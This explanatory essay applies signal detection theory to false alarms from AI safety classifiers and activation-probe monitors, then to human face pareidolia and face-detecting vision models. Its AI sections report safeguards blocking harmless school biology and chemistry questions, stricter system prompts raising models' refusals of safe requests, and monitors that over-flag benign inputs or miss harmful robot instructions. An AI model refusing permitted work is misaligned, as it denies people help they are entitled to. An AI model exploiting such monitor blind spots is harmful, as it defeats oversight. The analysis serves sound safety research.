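# False alarms from narrowly trained safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

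## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Companies that offer AI models to the public also run smaller models, called safety classifiers, to screen requests and replies for particular harms such as help with biological weapons. These classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. In June 2026 an anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave 120 questions from a standard academic benchmark to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. The model's safety classifier blocked 43 of them, including all fifteen on high-school biology. One of the blocked questions was a high-school exam question about natural selection in giraffes. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

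The general problem is overcalling, which means that a detector reports a category more often than it is present in some class of inputs. Overcalling is a particular worry with unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs, which are of a kind missing or scarce in the detector's training and calibration data. People do something similar when they see a face in a cloud, which psychologists call pareidolia. Psychologists also supplied the standard tool for analysing such errors, signal detection theory. It applies to classifiers almost unchanged, because they also turn a noisy score into a yes or a no.

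### From input to flag

A harm classifier takes in text and outputs a numerical score for membership in a harmful category. The text can be the user's request, the model's reply, or both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a system with separate input and output classifiers against systems that use a single classifier for the whole exchange. The text can also include material the user never typed. The checks on Fable 5 cover memory, connected sources, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

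Developers pick a threshold, usually by looking at scores on a sample of inputs called the calibration set, and the system flags any input that scores above the threshold. They decide separately what happens to flagged inputs. On Fable 5, flagged requests go to a less capable model by default. Another system might refuse them or alert a human reviewer.

The broader term "monitor" covers any system that watches an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and raises flags. Some monitors use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) instead of its text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes the calculation. The activations at one layer form a table with one row per token (a word or piece of a word) and as many columns as the layer's width. The probe reduces this table to one number, for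 instance by taking a mean or a maximum over the tokens, and a sigmoid function maps that number to a score between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a network holds and where, and only later became safety monitors.

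The theory below depends only on the order of the scores and the position of the threshold. It does not require sigmoid outputs to be accurate probabilities, and nothing guarantees that 90% of the inputs with a score of 0.9 are harmful.

### Two distributions and a threshold

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory's founding idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. The same weight feels a little heavier on one lifting than on the next, so the lighter of two weights occasionally feels heavier, and a person who picks it is reporting what they felt rather than guessing. Similarly, a classifier's scores for harmless requests vary with wording and topic, and a few of these requests score as high as a typical harmful one.

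In this example, a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for harmless inputs and another with mean 3 for harmful inputs. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. A harmful input is a hit if it scores above the threshold and a miss if it scores below. A harmless input is a false alarm if it scores above the threshold and a correct rejection if it scores below. The false alarm rate, which engineers call the false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold, here 1%. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that score above it, here 75%. The miss rate is therefore 25% and the correct rejection rate is 99%.

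The false alarm rate is measured only on harmless inputs, and the miss rate only on harmful ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common harmful inputs are in the traffic. If they are rare, precision can be low even when the false alarm rate is 1%.

Lower the threshold to 1.33 and the hit rate climbs to 95%, but the false alarm rate climbs to 9%. Raise it to 3.33 and false alarms all but vanish while the hit rate drops to 37%. No setting improves both. For that the two distributions must overlap less, a point that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, make in their guide to the formulas. The theory therefore describes a detector with two numbers, one for the overlap and one for the threshold:

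d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.01) is −2.33. In the example d′, the sensitivity, comes to 0.67 + 2.33 = 3.00, which recovers the distance between the two means. The criterion c comes to −½(0.67 − 2.33) = 0.83. This is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the distributions, which is at 1.5. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means readiness. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

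Two people with equally good memories can get different shares of answers right. Wixted gives the example of a memory test in which one person says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, while another says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Their average accuracy is 84% and 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. They differ only in how readily they say "old".

The threshold can also be described by the likelihood ratio, β, which is the height of the harmful distribution at the threshold divided by the height of the harmless one. At a threshold of 2.33, β is about 12, so a score of 2.33 is about 12 times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones. Whether that is enough evidence to act on depends on the base rate of harm and on how serious each kind of error is.

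The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Under the example's assumptions, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) = 0.98, where Φ is the inverse of z.

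Those assumptions may not hold. If the distributions are not normal, or if one is wider than the other, d′ changes when the threshold moves even though the overlap stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov question the equal-width assumption in particular. For safety classifiers, the upper tail of the harmless distribution matters most, because a 1% false alarm rate depends entirely on the highest-scoring hundredth of harmless inputs, and a normal curve fitted to the bulk of the scores may describe that hundredth badly. The example helps in thinking about the problem, but it does not give a real system's false alarm rate.

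The two measures can distinguish a change in response bias from a change in sensitivity in real models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models the same requests under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation). They counted a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm. The value of c was lower under prompts that stressed refusing (0.30) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55), and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Sensitivity changed less, and less consistently. When the prompts spelled out conditions for refusing and added a rule for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from noise. A language model labelled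 the responses, and a human rater agreed with 72 of the 105 labels they checked, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact values. Still, a developer who saw only the extra refusals of unsafe requests would have concluded that the stricter prompts made the models better at spotting harm.

### Two causes of overcalling

Suppose a team measures the false alarm rate on some new class of harmless inputs and finds 9%, where it had expected 1%. The threshold may simply be too low. Or the threshold may be where it always was, and these harmless inputs may score higher than the ones in the calibration set. The running example can produce the 9% in either way, and in a third that combines features of both:

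| Situation | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | False alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 0 | 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Threshold lowered | 0 | 3 | 1.33 | 9% | 95% | 3.0 | −0.17 |
| Harmless scores moved up | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 9% | 75% | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| All scores moved up | 1 | 4 | 2.33 | 9% | 95% | 3.0 | −0.17 |

The false alarm rate is the same in the last three rows, so it is not enough to identify what went wrong, and different causes need very different remedies. If the threshold is too low, raising it back restores the detector's original performance. If only the harmless scores have moved, raising the threshold to 3.33 returns the false alarm rate on the new inputs to 1% but cuts the hit rate to 37%, because the classifier has become worse at telling the two groups apart.

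Adding the hit rate distinguishes a lowered threshold from a rise in the harmless scores alone, but not from a rise in all the scores, since those two rows agree in every measured rate. In psychology, *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* points out that signal detection theory locates the criterion, or threshold, only relative to the internal responses. Without a direct measure of the internal state, a moved criterion and moved distributions therefore explain the data equally well. A similar dispute arose over reasoning experiments in which people judged arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* objects that the analysis had fixed one quantity at zero in advance, which forced the data to look like a shift of criterion. The system prompts above present the same ambiguity, since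 a strict prompt might lower a model's threshold for refusing or make it rate every request as somewhat more dangerous, and the refusal rates would be the same.

A classifier's operator has an advantage over a psychologist here, because the operator knows the threshold and can log the scores. The simplest check is to run familiar harmless inputs through the same classifier at the same threshold. If their false alarm rate is also 9%, the threshold is too low for everything. If it is still 1%, the difference comes from the new inputs. Telling the last two rows of the table apart also requires harmful examples of the new kind, which may be hard to find. The average false alarm rate across all harmless traffic does little to identify the cause. If scores for a tenth of that traffic have risen as in the table, the average is 1.8%, but a threshold of 2.10 would produce the same rate with no change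 in scores.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the threshold for a linear probe was set using harmless prompts that sounded alarming. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. The underlying model refused only 4% of the same prompts. The probe flagged so many because harmless prompts in this style scored higher than the ones used to set the threshold.

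*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that keep the same weights and threshold while the model underneath them changes. The false alarm rate shifted although the AUROC changed little. The last row of the table shows a similar pattern, with the AUROC staying at 0.98 while false alarms rise ninefold. An alarm rule based on the AUROC caught 1.9% of the damaged cases. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts returned the false alarm rate to its target in all nine test conditions of the first phase, so the false alarms in those conditions came from an outdated threshold.

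Resetting a classifier's threshold cannot make its scores better at separating harmful inputs from harmless ones. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows this for missed harm. Guards with thresholds set on harmless chat missed harmful instructions to robots. New thresholds, set on 71 harmless robot instructions, closed most of the gap in detection for one level of implied harm, where the AUROC was already 0.98 or higher. At another level, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, and the guards could catch more harm only by raising many more false alarms. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a classifier may rank unfamiliar inputs as well as before, even though a score of 0.9 no longer indicates the same risk. A result at one fixed threshold cannot show whether the problem is the threshold, the ranking or the risk that each score indicates.

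### False alarms about what?

Whether a block is a false alarm depends on the category it is judged against, and the category a classifier enforces can be much wider than the harm that motivates it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because useful and dangerous biology are hard to tell apart and a mistake could be catastrophic. Blocking the giraffe question was a hit under that policy, but a false alarm as a judgement about biological weapons. Similarly, four of the fifteen virology questions in the anonymous test got through, which was right as far as harm goes, because they were exam questions, but a miss under a policy of blocking biology.

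Anthropic uses "false positive" both ways. The post defines false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its scope, but also applies the term to low-risk requests that the company had chosen to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these deliberately blocked requests a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

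A developer can build such a margin by lowering the threshold, or by labelling neighbouring harmless requests as positives in training. The second method deliberately raises the scores of those requests. An outside tester who cares only about actual harm would see raised scores on harmless requests, and could easily mistake a decision about scope for an effect of unfamiliarity. So a high block rate on school biology is, on its own, weak evidence that a classifier mishandles unfamiliar inputs.

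Some blocks look like errors whether the classifier is meant to detect biology or weapons. One of the chemistry questions that the Fable 5 classifier blocked concerned the Gibbs phase rule, which gives the number of phases that can coexist in a mixture. The rule has nothing to do with weapons and, as ordinarily understood, little to do with biology. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports blocks on prompts as simple as a greeting, but the checks also cover memory and files, so the greeting may not have triggered them. Claburn also quotes Anthropic's figure that the safeguards trigger in less than five percent of sessions on average. That figure counts correct and mistaken flags together, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate for either biology or weapons.

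## When people see faces in noise: expectation and response bias

Psychologists who study pareidolia can count mistaken reports separately from correct ones because they make the images and know which contain a face. In a typical experiment, half the images are random noise and half are noise mixed with a photograph of a face, and participants say whether each image held a face. A yes to a face image is a hit, and a yes to pure noise is a false alarm. Researchers calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) from these two rates, just as they would for a classifier. Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016), in *You Don’t See What I See*, made their face images by replacing 70% to 77% of the pixels with noise. The noise had roughly the spatial structure of natural scenes, which they think is also why people see so much in clouds. Their participants reported a face in 63% of the face images and 23%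 of the noise images.

However, a yes can mean different things. Most people who see a face in a cloud don't believe a face is there. Clinicians who use pareidolia to study hallucinations check for this belief. In *The Pareidolia Test*, if a patient says "It looks like X", the examiner asks whether X is actually in the picture and counts the answer as an illusion only if the patient says yes. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease* applies the same rule to 40 noise images, eight of which contain a face. Experiments on healthy people usually record only a key press, so a false alarm could be a vivid illusion, a faint resemblance or a guess.

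### Reports of faces in pure noise

In *Seeing Jesus in toast*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2014) trained participants on images containing faces that were at first easy and then hard to see. They then told participants that half of the next images would contain a face, but showed them only noise. Participants reported faces in 34% of these images, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. They did the same task with letters in sessions a week apart, as Live Science's *Why It's Perfectly Normal to See Jesus in Toast* describes, and reported letters in 38% of the noise images. Brain scans showed that the right fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to most other objects, was more active when participants reported a face that wasn't there, and its activity was greater when the impression of a face was stronger.

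The test included no real faces, so there is no hit rate from which to calculate sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c). The experiment shows that people often say yes when they expect faces, but not whether the expectation changed their sensitivity, their criterion or both.

Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, used almost the same procedure on 699 students in three experiments, and also published the results of the training blocks. In the first experiment, students said "face" to 6% of the noise images during the harder training block, when half the images contained faces. In the next block the real faces disappeared without warning, and the false alarm rate rose to 29%, then to 39% in the main run. The noise came from the same generator throughout, and if it resembled a face equally in every block, the students' threshold for saying "face" fell by about one standard deviation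 when the faces disappeared and by another 0.3 in the main run.

The instructions suggest a reason. Rieth and colleagues had told the students to answer "face" about half the time, and repeated the advice just before the faces disappeared. While half the images contained a visible face, accurate answers met this quota. Afterwards only false alarms could. (The 39% also leaves out about a quarter of the students, including anyone who reported fewer than five faces in the 480 test images. With everyone included it is 32%.)

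In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) showed Liu's images to 82 adults without telling them that half contained a target, to relieve them of the pressure to report things they had not seen. The false alarm rate was about 10%, down from 34%, and 30% of the participants reported nothing at all in the pure noise block. They also showed each image more briefly, so the change in instructions may not explain the whole drop. But the false alarm rate clearly depends on more than human vision and the images.

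### What expectation changes

An experiment must include real targets as well as noise to measure how expectation affects d′ and c. Partos and colleagues told three groups of students, 95 people in all, to expect faces in 25%, 50% or 75% of the images, but every group saw faces in 50% of them. Expectation changed both measures. Compared with the group that expected 50%, the group that expected 75% had more hits (by about eight percentage points) and more false alarms. Because c falls when both rates rise, these students were readier to say yes. Their d′ was also lower, by 0.26. The group that expected 25% had a stricter criterion and a d′ that was higher by 0.21, although neither its hit rate nor its false alarm rate differed reliably from the middle group's.

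A shift in threshold could have changed d′ without any change in participants' eyesight. If scores for faces are more spread out than scores for noise, the calculated d′ falls when the threshold is lowered and rises when it is raised, which is the pattern Partos and colleagues found. A wider spread is plausible because their face images mixed three levels of degradation.

Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, truthfully told participants how common targets would be. Each of the 723 participants looked for either faces or houses, first in 100 images, half of which contained a target, and then in another 100, of which either 25% or 75% did. The false alarm rate was 15% when targets were rare, 22% when they appeared in half the images and 26% when they were common. The criterion fell from 0.15 to −0.05 to −0.13 across the same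 conditions. For faces, d′ did not change, so expectation affected only the criterion. For houses, d′ was somewhat higher when targets were rare. The house pictures varied more in appearance than the faces, which again fits the idea that d′ depends on the threshold when scores are widely spread.

These participants moved their criterion in the right direction, but not nearly as far as the odds justified. Someone who minds both kinds of error equally should say yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold β of (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate. This threshold is 3 when a quarter of the images contain a target and one third when three quarters do. The criterion c equals ln β divided by d′, so at the participants' average d′ of 1.57 the best criteria were about 0.70 and −0.70. These are five times as far apart as the criteria participants used.

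A strong expectation and a low threshold are hard to tell apart. An observer who multiplies the prior odds of a face by the likelihood ratio, and says yes when the product is greater than 1, gives the same answers as one who ignores the prior and accepts weaker evidence. *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals* showed people 40 face images and 60 noise images and fitted a Bayesian model to each person's answers to estimate how strongly that person expected faces. A signal detection analysis would attribute much the same behaviour to a low threshold. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether the noise looked more like a face to someone who expected one.

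In *Flowers in the Attic*, Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020) changed the base rate without telling participants. They had 26 students look for faces and for flowers in images, half of which contained one. Another 29 students did the same task when only a quarter of the images contained one. Both groups got identical instructions, which led them to expect equal numbers. The false alarm rate and sensitivity were about the same in both experiments, whereas in Partos's experiment a false statement about the base rate had changed both.

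I would not conclude from this that people ignore the true rate.

The two groups were small. Their d′ for faces was about 0.3, so they could barely tell faces from noise and had little chance of noticing that faces had become rare. Studies of people who screen for rare targets do find that rarity changes their judgement.

Bowman, Bruce and colleagues (2017), in *Compensatory shifts in visual perception are associated with hallucinations*, tested expectations about what an object might be, rather than how often one appears (the base rate). They showed a prime before half of their 40 images. The prime was a picture related in meaning to the object that might be hidden in the noise. The participants were 20 healthy older adults and 35 people with Lewy body disorders (a group that includes Parkinson's disease), 16 of whom had recurrent visual hallucinations. In the healthy group, priming raised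 sensitivity (d′) from 2.37 to 2.85, with more hits and fewer false alarms. The rises in the patient groups with and without hallucinations were too small to distinguish from chance. Priming did not reliably move the criterion within any group.

### The template behind the false alarms

A low threshold explains why people often say yes, but not why they say yes to one patch of noise and no to the next. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) studied this by showing observers white noise, in which every pixel is independent, and asking them to detect the letter S or, in a second experiment, a smile on a face. The noise never contained either, but the observers firmly believed they had seen them.

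In this method, called reverse correlation, the researcher takes each pixel's average brightness in the images that drew a yes and subtracts its average brightness in the images that drew a no. Suppose an observer compares each image with a mental template and says yes when the total match over all the pixels passes a threshold. The images that pass will tend to be slightly brighter where the template is bright and slightly darker where it is dark. Over enough trials, the random variation cancels out and the difference between the averages takes on the shape of the template. In Gosselin and Schyns's experiments, this recovered the representations behind the reported S and the reported smile.

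A classifier produces false alarms in a similar way. The template determines which harmless inputs score highest, and those that pass the threshold become false alarms. Changing the threshold changes how many false alarms there are without changing the template.

Rieth and colleagues applied a version of the method to their students. When the students looked for faces in unmarked noise, the result was scattered dark patches, mostly on the left, with no obvious structure. When every image included a head-sized oval, dark regions appeared roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. One explanation is that people respond to face-like patterns wherever they occur, and adding up faces in different positions blurs them together, which the oval would have prevented by lining them up. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* reports a similar basic template, inferred from observers who also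 looked for faces in pure noise.

So people are not pressing keys at random. Some noise images do look a little like faces, and these draw more false alarms. Müller and Hartmann found two noise images that participants classified as faces unusually often. When they looked at the images themselves they saw accidental facial features, and removed both from the analysis. (Researchers have since built a mathematical model of which images induce pareidolia.)

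A recovered template does not prove that the observers saw illusory faces. Someone who sees no faces, but has been told to say yes half the time, would sensibly pick the images that look most like a face. Reverse correlation would recover a face from those answers too. The brain scans help only a little, because comparing noise with a remembered face might also activate the fusiform face area.

### Cheap false alarms and costly misses

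One proposal is that people are prone to see faces that are not there because evolution favoured the tendency. Mistaking a bush for a lurking stranger wastes a few seconds, but failing to notice a real stranger may be dangerous. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss generalised this reasoning as error management theory. If one kind of error was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful error, even if people make more errors overall.

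The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls a similar idea about defences such as anxiety the smoke detector principle. If an undetected fire is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1%. Most of its alarms may then be false even though it is set correctly. In *The neural correlates of illusory face perception*, Feng, Liu and colleagues suggest that the visual system is highly tuned to faces, possibly because faces matter so much socially or because people are expert at processing them. Expertise could come from practice alone, even if missing a face and seeing one that isn't there were equally bad.

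In the first experiment by Partos and colleagues, 102 students described whatever they saw in noisy images. Of the detailed things they reported that were not there, 36% included human faces or facial features, 25% were animals or mythical creatures and 20% were humanoid figures. This fits the theory, which would lead us to expect people and animals because they were the most harmful things for our ancestors to miss. However, about half of the real pictures in the experiment were cartoons, mostly of animals with human features, which may have suggested these answers.

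The theory also implies that when misses are worse than false alarms, people with poor sensitivity should be more willing to say yes. The best β is then below 1, so ln β is negative, and dividing it by a smaller d′ gives a lower c. Bowman and colleagues propose that their hallucinating patients compensate in this way, accepting illusory objects as real to avoid missing true ones. The patients' d′ was only 0.46 without a prime, and their false alarm rate was 63%.

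The support for this is thin. The hallucinating patients' criterion differed reliably only on unprimed trials, and only from that of patients without hallucinations, not from that of the healthy adults. The paper prints their criterion, c, as 0.28, which would mean reluctance to report an object, but its text describes the opposite. Calculating c from the group's average hit and false alarm rates gives about −0.2, so the printed sign may be a mistake. The scoring is another complication, because a patient who saw a teapot in the wrong part of the image was given a false alarm and no hit. The hallucinating patients also had worse eyesight and lower cognitive scores than the other groups, and the experiment cannot separate deliberate or automatic compensation from a general difficulty with the task.

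The results from healthy people are more direct evidence against a built-in bias towards faces. Such a bias should give a negative c, or a β below 1, when people have no special reason to expect faces. In Partos's second experiment, about 70% of participants had a β above 1, so they leaned towards saying no. Cropper and colleagues found a positive average c when half the images contained a target. In Müller and Hartmann's experiment, c was close to neutral for faces, at 0.03, and −0.05 for houses.

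Letters and houses can draw more false alarms than faces. Liu's participants reported letters slightly more often than faces, and Müller and Hartmann's participants reported houses in 25% of noise images and faces in 17%. Writing is far too recent for natural selection to have set a special threshold for letters. Instructions and practice explain the letter results well enough, and they could explain many of the face results too.

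A defender of error management theory can reply that missing a face has no consequences in a laboratory, so a well-designed mind would not lower its threshold there. This is reasonable if the bias responds to the stakes, but a fixed bias should show up in the laboratory too. An experiment could test whether the bias responds to the stakes by paying people more for avoiding misses than for avoiding false alarms, and checking whether they lower their thresholds more for faces than for letters or houses. None of the experiments above varied the consequences of errors. They show that people's thresholds change with their expectations, which is compatible with the theory but would also be true of any observer who made some use of the odds.

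### Different tasks, different people

Researchers also measure pareidolia with photographs of clouds, tree trunks and buildings in which most people can find a face or an animal. Lhotka and colleagues gave 82 adults both a noise task and a picture task. In the picture task, 24 of the 36 photographs contained a figure that people in a pilot test had found, and participants scored a hit for finding it. A high score on the picture task therefore means seeing resemblances that other people also see, while a high score on the noise task means reporting things that nobody had put in the images.

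False alarms in noise were not significantly correlated with anything else in the study, including the number of figures people found in the photographs. People who found more figures in the photographs did score higher on a questionnaire about delusional ideas (a correlation of 0.36). Lhotka and colleagues also measured how people experienced ambiguous images, such as the drawing that can be either a vase or two faces. Theories that explain perception as a mixture of sensory input and prediction often treat these images and pareidolia as products of the same process. If they were, people prone to one might be prone to the other, but Lhotka and colleagues found no common factor linking them. The noise task was a poor test of this because so many people had no false alarms that there was little variation to correlate. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat a person's score on one pareidolia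 task as a measure of a general tendency to see things.

Some of the larger samples show a small link between personality and false alarms. Partos and colleagues found that positive schizotypy, a trait that includes unusual perceptual experiences and mildly odd beliefs in healthy people, accounted for about 9% of the variation in false alarms. High scorers had both a lower threshold and a lower d′, so they were readier to say yes and also worse at telling faces from noise. What the researchers had told people to expect accounted for a further 26%.

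Smaller studies have produced conflicting results. Cropper and colleagues found a strong correlation between unusual experiences and readiness to report faces in their first experiment (−0.56 with c, among 26 people) but a weaker and unreliable one in their second. Tagami and Imaizumi (2020), in *No Correlation Between Perception of Meaning and Positive Schizotypy*, found none among 35 Japanese students. Samples this small can easily miss or exaggerate a small effect. Lhotka and colleagues cite a replication with more than 1,000 participants in which the correlation between hallucinatory experiences and false alarms was 0.14, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

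Belief in the paranormal has a similarly modest effect. In Müller and Hartmann's sample, people one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief had about 10% higher odds of a false alarm, which would raise a false alarm rate of 22% to just under 24%. Belief in conspiracy theories predicted false alarms only when 75% of the images contained a target. By comparison, the announced change in the base rate from 25% to 75% raised the false alarm rate from 15% to 26%.

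## When vision models see faces that are not there

Researchers can choose every image used to train a vision model, whereas they can't control which faces a person sees while growing up. They can train one network on human faces and another on a wider range of faces, then compare their outputs on pictures of handbags and wall sockets. This directly tests an obvious explanation for false alarms, that a detector trained on one narrow category learns to find it everywhere.

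Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, ran the first large test. They searched a huge collection of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces" and kept about 5,000 photographs of objects in which people see a face. One annotator drew a box around each face and recorded what it most resembled, such as a human, an animal or a cartoon character. (The annotator judged only about half of the faces to be accidents. The others seemed to be there by design.)

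### A narrow detector that missed illusory faces

The detector in the test was RetinaFace, which had learned from a standard collection of photographs of people. Hamilton and colleagues scored it by average precision, the precision of its boxes averaged over the hit rates it reaches as the threshold falls. A box around an illusory face counted as correct here, so a high score means that the detector found the same faces as the annotator. They then trained two versions of the detector further, on different kinds of face:

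| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Narrow training did not make the detector report too many faces. The detector trained on human faces missed most of the illusory ones, and a strict threshold cannot explain this because average precision covers every threshold. It found more of them after training on animal faces as well, although that training contained no illusory faces. The fair baseline for animal faces is the second row, which had the same amount of extra training. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that animal faces closed about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. That is right for the ResNet50 version, but for the MobileNet version it was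 less than a third.

RetinaFace may have reported so few faces because its training included many counterexamples. Photographs of people also contain walls, trees and cars, and a detector learns to treat whatever lies outside the face boxes as background. Although RetinaFace was trained to detect a narrow category, its training therefore covered a wide range of things outside that category. A classifier trained on few harmless examples would lack that range. Every test photograph contained a face-like object, so the scores do not show how often the retrained detectors would report faces in ordinary photographs.

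Models can miss illusory animals too. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 250 cloud shapes out of 50 photographs of the sky and ran two recognition models, CLIP and OneFormer, on them. Neither model found an animal in any of the clouds, including one in which 60% of the people surveyed saw a sheep or a horse.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, varied the training task as well as the images. They trained five networks of the same design on photographs of 1,714 people, photographs of 423 kinds of object, or both. One network learned to tell people apart, another to tell objects apart, and a third to do both. The other two were trained on both sets of photographs, one with all the faces grouped into a single class and the other with all the objects grouped into a single class. They then showed each network 32 real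 faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 similar objects without a face, and measured which images produced similar activity in its layers.

In the network trained only to tell people apart, illusory faces produced activity that hardly resembled the activity for real faces. Its activity correlated at most 0.12 with an idealised pattern that groups illusory faces with real faces, and up to 0.58 with one that groups them with objects. For the network trained both to tell people apart and to recognise objects, the highest correlations were 0.25 with the face grouping and 0.36 with the object grouping. Training on objects alone was enough to make illusory faces resemble real ones, with the correlation with the face grouping reaching 0.31.

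The double training made the network rely more on the right features. Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new output layer that classified images as face or object, then covered parts of the illusory faces to find which areas supported each answer. In the network trained on both tasks, 72% of the area of the "eyes" supported "face". In the network trained only on people, 46% of the area supported "face" and slightly more supported "object".

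Similar activity is not itself a false alarm, because the network's answer depends as much on the output layer as on the layers before it. With its original output layer, the network trained only on people could not have rejected a teapot, however different the teapot looked from a face, because its only possible answers were the 1,714 people.

### Why moderately complex images produce the most faces

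People see faces in some textures far more often than in others. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a detector that looks for four parts of a face (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region of the image. The detector reports a face if every region contains exactly one copy of the right part and none of the other three.

In a random image, suppose that each kind of part turns up in each region independently, λ times on average. The number of copies then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly n copies is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. This gives λe^(−λ) for exactly one copy and e^(−λ) for none. A face needs four right parts to appear once and twelve wrong ones (three in each of four regions) to be absent:

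P(face) = (λe^(−λ))⁴ × (e^(−λ))¹² = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

(The general formula printed in the paper omits the exponential factor for the right parts. It would give e^(−12λ) here, which contradicts the paper's own result for four parts.)

The logarithm of this probability is 4 ln λ − 16λ. Its slope, 4/λ − 16, is zero at λ = 1/4, where the probability peaks at (1/4)⁴e^(−4), or about 0.00007. At this rate each region contains one part of some kind on average, which is the number a face requires. When λ is 0.05, the probability is about 25 times lower because parts are usually missing. When λ is 1, it is about 600 times lower because stray parts almost always prevent a face.

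These exact values depend on arbitrary choices. For example, if the two eyes count as the same kind of part, a face requires only eight absences instead of twelve, so the peak moves to λ = 1/3 and becomes three times as high. The useful prediction is that false faces should be most common in images of medium complexity.

To test it, Hamilton and colleagues asked 14 people to count the faces in noise images at nine levels of detail, from smooth blobs to fine grain. The counts were highest at an intermediate level, and every participant's counts peaked at or near it. Participants also spent a fairly long time on the finest images, which suggests they had not given up looking. The retrained detectors showed a similar peak on 5,000 noise images, as did the Viola-Jones detector, a much older design.

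This is encouraging but a weak test of the model, because almost any theory would predict few faces in a nearly blank image or in uniform grain. The experiment also varied the fineness of the noise without measuring λ, the rate at which eye-like or mouth-like shapes appeared. The instructions invited people to report any face they felt they saw, but this would more likely raise the counts at every level than create a peak.

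The peak also depends on the rule about stray parts. A detector that needs at least one right part in each region, and ignores everything else, reports a face with probability (1 − e^(−λ))⁴. This probability rises steadily towards 1 as images become more complex, so the most complex images would produce the most false alarms.

### Choosing among kinds of face

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) cropped each of 4,536 of the same photographs to the illusory face. RetinaFace found a face in about 1% of the crops. They then asked six other models to label each crop as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM) are vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Two are versions of CLIP, which compares an image with a short text for each category and picks the category whose text matches best. The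 sixth, ViT, uses no text and compares the crop with the average of the annotated examples in each category.

The annotator judged 3,408 of the faces to be nonhuman. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 56% of these as human, Qwen2-VL 51%, the larger CLIP 45%, the smaller CLIP 15%, and SmolVLM and ViT less than 5%.

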